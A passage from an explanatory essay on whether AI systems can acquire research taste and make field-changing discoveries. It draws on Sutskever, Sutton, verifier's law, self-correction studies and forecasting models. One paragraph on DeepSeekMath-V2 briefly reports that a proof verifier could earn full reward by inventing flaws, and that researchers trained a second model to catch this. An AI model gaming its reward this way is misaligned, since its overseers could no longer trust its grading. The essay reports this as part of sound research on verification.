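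Sutskever doesn't say outright that models lack research taste. Patel comes closer when he asks why a model that is superhuman at coding competitions doesn't also become a more tasteful programmer. If practice teaches a model little beyond the problems it is given, its success on them is poor evidence that it can choose problems well. But examples such as the recurring bug go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

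The interview also covers a possible mechanism for taste, the value function. In reinforcement learning this is an estimate, made partway through a task, of how well the task will turn out:

V(s) = expected final reward, starting from situation s

Without a value function, a model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and training then applies that grade to every step. Someone who loses a piece at chess doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. With a value function, a model that gives up on a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn at once to avoid it in similar situations. This would help the model choose approaches and decide when to stop.

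Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel asks whether pretraining might already give models something equivalent, and Sutskever allows that it could.

He also concedes that anything a model can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly." He thinks the deeper problem is generalization. He has ideas about how to fix it but declined to share them, so nobody outside his company can judge whether they are a breakthrough or a refinement. He expects AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

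When Patel asked Sutskever about his research taste, Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. For instance, he thinks the brain's neurons matter because there are so many of them, but its folds probably don't. When all three qualities are present, he forms a "top-down belief" that something like this has to work. That belief keeps him going when experiments contradict it, since a failed experiment may only mean there is a bug.

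Persistence of this kind is difficult to teach with reinforcement learning, which penalizes choices that lead to a bad result. But researchers can also persist with wrong ideas, and Nanda warns that they generally become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions become reliable. Patel asked Sutskever about taste because Sutskever's beliefs had led to success. Researchers who held just as firmly to ideas that failed are asked about their methods less often, so successful careers are a biased guide to how much conviction helps.

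### Learning on the job

If people develop taste by choosing projects and seeing how they turn out, language models are at a disadvantage because, as Transformer notes, their parameters stay frozen after training. A model that spends a month on a project that fails will start its next project with the same parameters. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

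In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could work out the algorithm for AGI, which people have failed to find for most of a century. Sutskever also puts continual learning at the center of his picture of superintelligence, which he imagines as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

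A model can already keep notes on its failures and read them before its next project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this from continual learning, which would change the model's parameters. A note such as "this method fails on small datasets" is useful wherever the model keeps it. But notes hold only what someone can put into words, and Nanda describes much of his own taste as feelings, including excitement at unexpected structure and unease about a hypothesis he would like to believe. *You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on experimentation and AI, makes a similar point about training AI on lab notes and expert interviews. People usually learn more from doing research than from reading or talking about it.

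Models might still accumulate taste across generations, because a developer can train the next model on records of everything the last one tried. No single model would learn from its own career, but each generation could start with the experience of thousands of projects, far more than any person gets through in a lifetime. *You Can't Skip Exploration* lists this sharing of experience among the advantages AI would have over human researchers.

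Extra copies cannot shorten the wait, however. If it takes five years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, ten thousand copies working on ten thousand problems would still wait five years for their ten thousand answers. If the field had moved on in the meantime, some of those answers would be about choices researchers no longer faced.

Researchers also disagree about how hard continual learning will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports Amodei's view that it is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas's prediction that researchers would solve it satisfactorily in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that methods for updating a model's parameters as it works may be closer than people assume. Even if these forecasts are right, continual learning wouldn't guarantee taste, since many people learn throughout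 a research career without becoming good at choosing problems.

### What taste is worth in compute

Taste matters less if a developer can make up for its absence by running more experiments. Suppose each experiment costs 10,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that train AI systems. If a fraction p of a researcher's experiments succeed, she needs on average 1/p experiments for each success:

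GPU-hours per success = 10,000 / p

If each try takes 10,000 GPU-hours, a researcher who succeeds once in 5 tries uses 50,000 GPU-hours per success, while one who succeeds once in 50 uses 500,000. In this case, the second researcher can make up for weaker taste by using ten times the compute.

Stopping bad experiments early can save almost as much compute as choosing better ones. Suppose the second researcher still chooses badly but learns to recognize, a tenth of the way through an experiment, that it will fail. For each success she now uses 1,000 GPU-hours on each of 49 failures and 10,000 on one complete run, or 59,000 in total. That is nearly as good as the colleague who chooses well but runs every experiment to the end. A good value function could save a model compute in this way.

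The exchange works only if both researchers produce successes of equal value and can recognize them. It also fails when p is zero, because no amount of compute helps a researcher who would never think to try the right experiment. To show that AI needs a new mechanism, a skeptic therefore has to argue that a model's chance of choosing a field-changing direction is zero, or too small for any realistic budget to make up for. If the chance is merely low, such discoveries will be expensive and slow to arrive.

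Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, needed only two GPUs. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's language models use, needed at most 64. Testing these ideas took little compute. But Patel asks how a company with fifty ideas would know which was the next transformer, since researchers came to trust the original only as it kept working at larger scales. Without good taste, a company has to test all fifty. Sutskever accepts that the transformer earned trust this way, although he thinks his own company has enough compute to prove its ideas.

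### Taste as a number that goes up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts a similar trade-off into its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It defines research taste as skill in setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and expresses it as the value a project gets from each experiment. Research effort is then a product:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

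Throughput depends on the compute available for experiments and the amount of coding labor. The forecasters set a median human researcher's taste at 1 and a top one-in-a-thousand researcher's at 3.7. They also assume diminishing returns to compute, so the median researcher would need more than seven times as much compute to match the top researcher.

AI systems get a taste score on the same scale. Their score rises with effective compute, the amount of computation that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable system. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by about the same factor, up to a limit. As the systems improve, they replace the human researchers whose taste they exceed. In these forecasts, AI acquires excellent taste through continued progress, without a separate invention.

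The forecasters are especially interested in a feedback loop. Better taste produces better AI software, which produces AI with better taste, but further improvements also get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of the software, m the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β a measure of how quickly improvements get harder. If compute and experiment throughput stay fixed,

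growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β)

When m is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. When β is greater, progress slows. For example, if every doubling of efficiency multiplied taste by 1.5 but made the next doubling twice as hard, the growth rate would fall by a quarter with each doubling. The parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 38 percent chance of a taste-only singularity.

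These results aren't evidence against the skeptics, because the forecasters assumed that taste improves smoothly with effective compute. They also say that some of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. Measuring taste with a single number hides the distinction skeptics care about most. An AI that avoided badly designed experiments might get three times as much from its compute. That would count as a large gain in taste in their model, even if the AI never chose a research direction as productive as the transformer.

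Another forecast gives taste a smaller role. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. It also predicts extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste. A skeptic could reply that the remaining work might include choosing the research direction, and that automating everything else helps little if that choice is wrong.

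### Learning taste from past outcomes

Anthropic suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", which systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Taste is a kind of prediction, so a developer could try to train it by collecting thousands of old research proposals, hiding how they turned out, and rewarding a model for predicting the results. The model wouldn't have to run the projects itself. Researchers have begun to test and train models in similar ways. Nanda tells human beginners to do much the same, guessing a paper's results before reading them and a mentor's advice before asking for it.

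Skeptics answer that past outcomes reflect the standards and tools of their time. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusts its connections with experience. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Sutskever says that even in the 1990s people had good ideas about AI but could produce only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. A model trained to predict the outcomes of AI projects up to then would have learned, correctly, that neural networks tended to disappoint, but they now underlie every large language model.

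This answer is much weaker for ordinary research, where next year's standards will be close to this year's. *You Can't Skip Exploration* compares taste to capital that loses value as the frontier moves, slowly in steady fields and very quickly in AI. A model could therefore learn excellent taste for ordinary research and keep it up to date with new results. Anthropic concedes more to the skeptics. It says the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from scaling at all, and might need a new idea such as a replacement for the transformer. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall in this way, because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

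People who kept working on neural networks had seen the same discouraging results. Sutskever persisted partly because of an analogy with the brain. A language model would also have learned that analogy, since it appears in many books and papers. It would be harder to learn from past outcomes when to trust the analogy over decades of disappointing experiments.

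## The view that models cannot tell which of their new ideas are good

Richard Sutton thinks generative AI lacks the step of finding out afterwards whether an idea was any good, which even a researcher with excellent taste has to do. Unlike Wolf and Zahavy, he readily accepts that language models produce new things, but he doubts that they can tell which ones are good.

### Sutton's three steps

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a 2026 talk on AI in science and mathematics, Sutton tells an old joke about a reviewer who calls a paper novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He applies this to generative AI, meaning systems that learn from many examples to produce more of the same kind. He argues that the quality of a language model's good writing comes from its training data, while anything new in its writing comes from chance, because the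 model picks each token partly at random. He says the same of world models that learn from examples, so the remedy that Zahavy and LeCun favor would not be enough for him.

For most purposes this does no harm, since someone who asks for a summary doesn't want new facts in it. Science needs results that are new and good at once, and Sutton thinks getting them takes three steps:

- Variation produces many different possibilities.
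- Evaluation finds out which of them work.
- Selective retention keeps those and builds on them.

Evolution and the scientific method both follow these steps. A pretrained language model can do the first, because it can answer the same question in many ways. But Sutton says that pretraining gives it no way to evaluate those answers as it produces them, so it has no basis for keeping one over another. It may therefore produce a good new idea and fail to keep it.

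His claim that the output is never both new and good is stronger than these steps require. Natural selection can keep a useful mutation only after random mutation has produced it. Sutton also says that variation is usually partly informed, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories to test at random. A model that chooses at random among continuations it learned from a large body of science might also produce something new and good. It is more defensible to claim that the model could produce such an idea and fail to recognize that it is good.

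### A missing component

Sutton thinks some existing AI systems are capable of true discovery. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, his examples include AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Each has an evaluation loop. The result of a Go game shows whether AlphaGo's moves were good enough to win. A proof checker accepts or rejects the steps that AlphaProof writes. Claude Code runs the programs it writes and receives any error messages.

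All three use neural networks, and Claude Code is a language model running in a loop. So Sutton's skepticism is about a missing component that engineers have already added in several fields. His argument gives little support to the claim that general intelligence needs a discontinuous breakthrough, at least where someone can state the goal clearly enough for a machine to test progress toward it.

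AlphaFold is also on his list, but it fits badly because it learned to predict protein shapes mostly from examples that experimenters had already worked out. If its predictions count as discoveries, learning from examples sometimes produces results that are new and good.

The criticism also covers fewer language models than it seems to. Sutton grants that some go beyond learning from examples, and he criticizes language models only to the extent that they don't. Developers now train leading models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a verifier has already influenced which answers those models tend to give. But that verifier is usually absent when someone uses the model, and it never checked the new idea the model has produced.

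Sutton does want one further change, reliable continual learning. A neural network starts from random parameters and gradually loses its ability to learn. His group's method maintains some variation by occasionally resetting little-used neurons to small random values. That looks like a refinement of present methods, although The Decoder describes continual learning as a large open problem for his wider plans.

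Sutton argues that fully autonomous discovery requires an explicit goal that the system has access to, such as the one set by the rules of Go. He also mentions explaining the data better as a goal for theories, but at first that goal would not have favored Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. How much his argument limits AI therefore depends on how many kinds of ideas someone can check.

### When checking is easier than solving

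Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. If the number is long enough, finding its factors is practically impossible, though checking them still takes a split second. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet security depends on this difference. It also mentions differential equations, where a student can guess a solution and substitute it into the equation to see whether it works. Checking is easier in these cases because it involves only one candidate, while solving the problem may mean searching through a great many.

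The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this asymmetry into a prediction in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
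3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind. Its language models propose programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. A slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer, so the system can improve step by step.

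Factoring a very large number meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. A quick check can confirm a correct answer, but it doesn't help anyone get closer to one, because a guess that is off by one is no more useful than any other wrong guess. Wei's law is also hard to refute, because a defender can claim that any task AI fails to solve wasn't solvable.

For other tasks, checking is no easier than solving. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. Claims that something has no flaws are also hard to check. A programmer can usually confirm a reported bug quickly, but to be sure that no bugs remain, she would have to consider everything the program might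 do.

By Wei's conditions, a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, belongs near the easy end of a scale, and a theory of consciousness belongs near the other:

| Idea | How people check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A program checks every step, often within minutes | Whether the theorem is the one people meant, or matters |
| A piece of software | Tests run in seconds or hours | Bugs that no test covers |
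| A new antibody | Laboratory measurements take days or months | Effects that appear only in patients |
| A new diet | A trial takes years | Small or very slow effects |
| A new direction for a field | Many researchers pursue it for years or decades | Benefits that depend on tools nobody has built yet |
| A theory of consciousness | Researchers disagree about what would settle it | Whether a being that cannot report its experience has any |

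Even where solutions are easy to check, the quality of the verifier matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test that uses unsolved mathematical problems, relies on the proof checker Lean because a proof that Lean accepts is definitive. Another test used a separate checking program for each problem, and its organizers removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. A test that relies on Lean can also miss correct solutions, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

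More computing power doesn't help much with the ideas that are hardest to verify. An experimenter can compare brain activity with what people report about their experience, but supporters of rival theories of consciousness disagree about how much such reports reveal. The comparison therefore fails Wei's first condition, and running it a million times faster would not produce a verifier.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

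Most verifiers make some mistakes, and when good ideas are rare, a small error rate does a lot of damage. Suppose 1 idea in 10,000 is good, and a verifier passes 90 percent of good ideas and 1 percent of bad ones. A model generates a million ideas:

- 100 are good, and 90 of them pass.
- 999,900 are bad, and 9,999 of them pass.

Of the 10,089 ideas that pass, 90 are good, or about 0.9 percent. If the model generates ten million ideas instead, about 900 good ones pass along with 99,990 bad ones, and the share is the same. In general, if p is the share of ideas that are good, t the share of good ideas that pass and f the share of bad ideas that pass, then

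share of passing ideas that are good = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of ideas doesn't appear in the formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens when a system generates N ideas and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random. Write a for pt, the chance that an idea is good and passes, and s for the chance that any idea passes. Then

chance of submitting a good idea = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

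With the numbers above, the chance is about 0.6 percent for 100 ideas, 0.9 percent for 1,000, and still 0.9 percent for a billion.

If the verifier passed every good idea, the share of passing ideas that are good would rise only to 1 percent. To raise that share to half, the verifier would have to pass no more than about 1 in 11,000 bad ideas. A better generator would help almost as much. If 1 in 100 generated ideas were good, 48 percent of the ideas passed by the original verifier would be good. So a system with more creativity or better taste could manage with a weaker verifier.

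A second check would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. About 81 good ideas and 100 bad ones would then pass both. In practice, mistakes tend to coincide. Iyengar studied eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. Adding judges and taking a majority vote can even increase the share of bad answers among those that pass. Iyengar found this on MATH-500, but not on a set of difficult science questions.

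Real systems show the same gap between producing a good answer and picking it out. When a small Llama model from 2024 answered mathematics problems over and over, it eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98 percent of them, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 percent.

An older study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), found a similar ceiling in programming. It used one set of tests to select programs and a longer set to find mistakes the first missed. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the first set but failed the second. In many cases, a weak model could not match a stronger model's single attempt, however many attempts it made.

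This ceiling matters less when a better test is available later. In the example with a million ideas, a laboratory that tested ideas at random would need 10,000 tests on average to find each good one, but only 112 if it tested just the ideas the verifier accepted. An unreliable verifier can therefore be a very useful first filter. Without the laboratory, each good idea stays mixed in with more than a hundred bad ones, which is the situation that worries Sutton.

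### Whether models can check their own answers

A language model can read what it has just written and criticize it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no help from tests, tools or people. Sutton's claim that a language model has no means of evaluation leaves out this possibility.

The early results, now outdated, supported Sutton. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by correcting themselves. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that the difficulty was in finding the mistakes, because the models could fix an error once told where it was.

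More recent results are mixed and depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers. One task was to assign true or false to each variable in a list so that a set of logical conditions all held. A model can check its answer against each condition, and revision removed about 66 percent of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 79 to 93 percent correct.

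The gains were smaller and less consistent on general reasoning and expert knowledge, and revision sometimes made answers worse. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 13 percent of its answers from right to wrong and slightly fewer from wrong to right. In a word-association game, it replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time, and its score fell. Gains tended to be larger on tasks that were easier to verify, where Wei would expect a verifier to work anyway. The experiment also didn't compare revision with answering the question several times, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt and not from recognizing a mistake.

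Some of the weakness may come from training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes work by Tsui, who found that models miss errors in their own output that they would correct in other text. Adding the word "Wait" restored some of this correction, and Tsui traced the gap to too few examples of correction in the training data. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about the quality of its answers, and that this information often differs from the model's stated confidence. Both findings suggest that models have some ability to judge their answers that they don't normally use.

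Better models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that a strong model makes fewer shallow mistakes, leaving deeper ones that are harder to fix. But the comparison included GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, and covered only a few systems.

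Training can make models much better at judging their own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote and graded a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to give the same scores. The verifier could get the full reward by giving the right score but inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check that the flaws were real. They then rewarded the model that wrote the proofs partly for solving the problem and partly for grading its own work accurately.

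In the last two rounds of this training, automatic scores entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. After training, when the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. By writing and checking many proofs for each problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model cannot evaluate its own work. The model learned to do so through reinforcement learning, without a new architecture or a formal proof checker. But the training began with human experts who could tell a good proof from a bad one, and somebody has already solved the problems used in competitions.

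### AI verifiers in research mathematics

Results on unsolved problems vary widely. Google's Aletheia, a system that writes proofs in ordinary language and checks them with its own verifier, tried 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and offered solutions to 212. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, mathematicians could grade 200 of these. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 of those 63, or 6.5 percent of the graded solutions, were correct under the intended reading. A formal proof checker would have rejected the wrong proofs but accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

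*QED* (2026), which describes another system for writing proofs, reports a much better record. Its verifier, which used GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. With so few cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in six. The count also leaves out any good proofs that the verifier rejected.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Aletheia worked through hundreds of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, so very few of its attempts were probably right. By the formula above, the same verifier would produce a much worse list from those attempts than from a set in which more were right. The two systems also used different verifiers, and the published counts don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

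AI verifiers can also find mistakes that people have missed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that found nontrivial errors in each of 11 mathematics papers, some in highly specialized areas such as the Langlands program. Experts confirmed the errors, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. Experts can confirm a specific error much more easily than the absence of errors, so this kind of result is easier to trust than a verdict that a paper is correct.

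### Learning what to test from experiments

Outside mathematics and programming, evaluating an idea may require an expensive experiment. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, argue that a language model's own assessments are especially unreliable for new candidates unlike its training data. They pair the language model, which proposes designs, with a statistical model that predicts how well each design will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The system tests designs that seem likely to perform well or provide useful information, and the statistical model learns from the results.

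In a test on antibody design, this system had reached a binding energy (lower is better) after 200 evaluations that was 18 percent below the one reached by a language model reflecting on its own. It also did better at designing molecules and at improving the code that trains a neural network. So a system can build part of its own evaluator as it works, as long as someone has said what to measure.

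Yu and colleagues exclude discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the possible answers, the goal or the method of evaluation. This exclusion seems to cover a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't cover every idea that changes a field. In November 1915, for example, Einstein could already check general relativity against the drift in Mercury's orbit, which the theory explained.

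## Why training data show so little of how revolutionary ideas are made

People have made few revolutionary discoveries, and the texts that describe them leave out most of the work. This makes it harder to teach a language model to make such discoveries by showing it how people made earlier ones.

### What the scientific record leaves out

Wolf's estimate of one or two paradigm shifts a year is generous, but even two a year would give only 600 examples from three centuries of science. A typical pretraining collection contains hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026, *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*). The examples also look very different. Kekulé closed a chain of atoms into a ring and Planck divided energy into units, so a learner would have to work out what such ideas have in common from a small sample.

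People don't learn to overturn a field by imitating hundreds of earlier cases either. Einstein practiced ordinary physics, which includes looking for contradictions, drawing analogies and following an assumption to its consequences. Training data contain many examples of all three. The shortage of examples of revolutions matters a lot if a revolution takes some skill that ordinary research never uses, but much less if it takes common skills applied to an assumption that nobody else has questioned.

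The record also leaves out how people arrived at a result. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a small example in October 2025. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT. He said someone who wanted to rebuild it wouldn't know where to start, because programmers write code in chunks and expand them, and the finished code doesn't show the order in which they did this.

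Chemists leave out even more. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, point out that laboratory conditions change with the seasons, and that chemists mention this only privately, if at all. Much of their skill, such as anticipating problems in a procedure, is hard for them to put into words. The written data are also uneven. In ChemPile, a large collection of chemistry texts, one set of crystal structures has 5.8 billion tokens, while a set for predicting yields from reaction recipes has 8,372.

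These gaps affect routine research too, and models have become useful there anyway. The loss of failed ideas is a problem more specific to revolutions. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals to overturn a theory is right, and that every right one is published but only 1 in 20 of the wrong ones is. For every 100 proposals, the published record would then contain one right one and about five wrong ones, so such proposals would seem to succeed one time in six instead of one in a hundred. A model could learn from this record what successful proposals look like, but not how often similar ones failed.

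Successful scientists may also make their discoveries sound tidier than they were. Kekulé published his ring structure for benzene in 1865, but the story that he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail comes from a speech he gave in 1890. Einstein had an idea in 1907 that he described as his happiest thought only around 1920, when he knew where it had led. Both accounts may be accurate, but people more easily remember the thoughts that mattered than the many that led nowhere. Zahavy's account of what machines lack depends heavily on Einstein's recollection. Einstein's two-year detour is better documented than most, because he published the mistaken theory and one of his notebooks from the period survives.

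### When almost every text supports the old view

Just before a revolution, almost everything in print supports the view that is about to fall. Suppose a collection of physics texts from early 1905 contains 10,000 passages that say whether light needs an ether. In 9,999 of them the author says it does, and in one the author says it doesn't. Pretraining reduces the model's loss, which for each passage is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what the author actually wrote. If the model gives probability q to the denial, its average loss over these passages is

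loss(q) = −[9,999 × ln(1 − q) + ln q] / 10,000

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 9,999 / (1 − q) = 1 / q, or q = 1/10,000. The loss there is about 0.001. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave the two claims equal probability, and 4.6 for one that was 99 percent sure there was no ether. Training would push that last model back toward the common view whether or not the ether exists.

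Developers may worsen the imbalance when they choose texts. Alampara and colleagues describe a method that scores each website by whether the language models that predict its text well also do well on standard tests, and keeps the highest-scoring sites. This is a sensible way to find reliable text, but the tests have accepted answers, so the method could discard a site whose author correctly disputed those answers.

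The calculation assumes that nothing else distinguishes the passages, but a real model's predictions depend on everything in its prompt. Suppose that a report of Michelson and Morley's experiment is 1,000 times as likely to come before a denial of the ether as before an endorsement. Including such a report in the prompt raises the odds of a denial from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, or from a probability of 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. The model couldn't have learned that ratio by counting, because its collection contained only one denial. It would have to generalize from other disputes in which awkward evidence came before a change of view.

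The model's probabilities describe what people write, but a prompt can also change which texts are relevant. For example, someone can ask for the best reasons to doubt the ether.

It is less clear how well this works when the old view is strong. The tests described earlier showed that models can drop a standard answer when the stated constraints rule it out. But when Karpathy, working on nanochat, replaced a standard component that synchronizes eight chips with his own code, the coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. He thought they remembered the typical ways of doing things too well. That was a year ago, and models have become much better at programming since then.

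Shahhosseini and colleagues report a similar tendency in scientific work. When evidence in the prompt conflicted with what models had learned in training, the models tended to favor what they had learned. Better search results often made the models' answers less varied, because the models stuck closely to the papers they were given. Researchers have begun to study the problem directly with models trained only on old texts.

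Reinforcement learning can take a model much further from the frequencies in its training texts. In a common version, which Kimuya and colleagues describe, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. For two competing answers whose rewards differ by d, the best possible result is

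new odds = old odds × e^(d / β)

If denying the ether earns a reward of 1 and endorsing it earns 0, a β of 1 multiplies the odds of a denial by only 2.7, and denials stay very rare. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the model denies the ether 69 percent of the time.

So an idea that is rare in the training texts isn't necessarily lost. But if a model makes the claim only once in 10,000 attempts, training rarely has a chance to reward it, and a verifier must also prefer it to the usual answer. In the version of training that Kimuya and colleagues describe, the reward is a prediction of which answer people will prefer, and in early 1905 most physicists would have preferred an answer that assumed the ether.

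### Whether models can go beyond their training data

Kimuya and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that a language model can only fill in between the examples it has seen. They call the limit the novelty horizon. A task lies beyond it if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The task needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data. For points on a flat sheet, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all.
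- The task needs reasoning about causes that the correlations in the training text don't capture.
- The task concerns something that became known only after the training data ended.

Kimuya and colleagues define a task as beyond the horizon exactly when the model cannot reliably do it. They therefore assume by definition, rather than prove, that the three conditions make a task impossible. They support this assumption by describing the model as a "statistical interpolator".

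Read literally, the last condition puts every future discovery out of a model's reach. That would include the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained the model that found it. The disproof shows that a model trained on older texts can find a new result, though one success doesn't show that it can do so reliably.

The convex hull condition depends on how one turns texts into points, which Kimuya and colleagues leave open. If each coordinate records whether a particular word stands at a particular place in a sentence, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, every sentence is a corner of a cube with many dimensions. No corner of a cube lies between the other corners, so every sentence the model hasn't seen is outside the hull. Yet models routinely write correct new sentences. With a cruder representation, such as one number for topic and one for style, almost everything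 would fall inside the hull, perhaps including Einstein's papers.

Kimuya and colleagues also argue that a model cannot plan or backtrack within a forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, and that any appearance of reasoning repeats patterns from the training data and is "not an internal search". But a model that works on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens, and each one depends on those before it. It can write down a guess, find a contradiction and try another, which is a search even if no single forward pass contains it. The two sides disagree about how far such a search can get from familiar ideas.

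Their experiment used an electrical short circuit with diodes, components that let current through mainly in one direction. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic readings of voltage and current. One prompt gave only the nominal supply values, while the other described the whole procedure. They then measured a real circuit. With the supply set to 2.5 volts, the average readings were:

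| Source of the readings | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Real circuit | 0.91 volts | 8.5 amperes |
| Model with the basic prompt | 2.50 volts | 50 amperes |
| Model with the full procedure | 0.05 volts | 4.9 amperes |

The noise was wrong too. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own errors, so the readings never obey Ohm's law exactly. The model's programs calculated one quantity from the other, and the deviations from the law were about a hundred trillion times smaller than in the real data.

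These failures are real but are weak evidence for a horizon. Students learn about independent measurement errors in introductory laboratory courses, so the model had very likely met the idea and failed to apply it. Kimuya and colleagues didn't ask any engineers to do the same task. They expected the model to do reasonably well at low voltages, where the familiar form of Ohm's law should hold, but it failed there too, and the current it gave fell as the voltage rose. So the failures don't begin where the horizon is supposed to be. The law they used as their standard also predicted the real voltages slightly worse than guessing the average every time.

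Kimuya and colleagues don't claim that language models can never generate novel data, but they don't expect scaling to be enough. They suggest adding a model of causes or a physical simulator, and they accept that a language model connected to a circuit simulator would probably do better on familiar kinds of circuit. Agents can already run circuit simulators, so at least this part of the remedy doesn't need a breakthrough.

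### Why models cannot simply write the missing data

If the record lacks false starts and failed revolutions, a developer could ask a model to invent them. Developers already generate artificial data where real data are scarce. Alampara and colleagues mention both simple rules that alter existing examples, such as rotating an image, and models that learn to generate new ones. Rotating an image adds no new chemistry, so invented research would have to come from a generative model.

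Karpathy objects that the outputs of language models have collapsed, meaning that the models produce the same few kinds of output again and again. Each invented notebook might look convincing, but a thousand of them might contain the same few wrong turns. Training on such data can narrow a model's outputs further. If an idea appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, a sample of 100 outputs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A new model trained only on a sample that misses the idea will have no examples of it.

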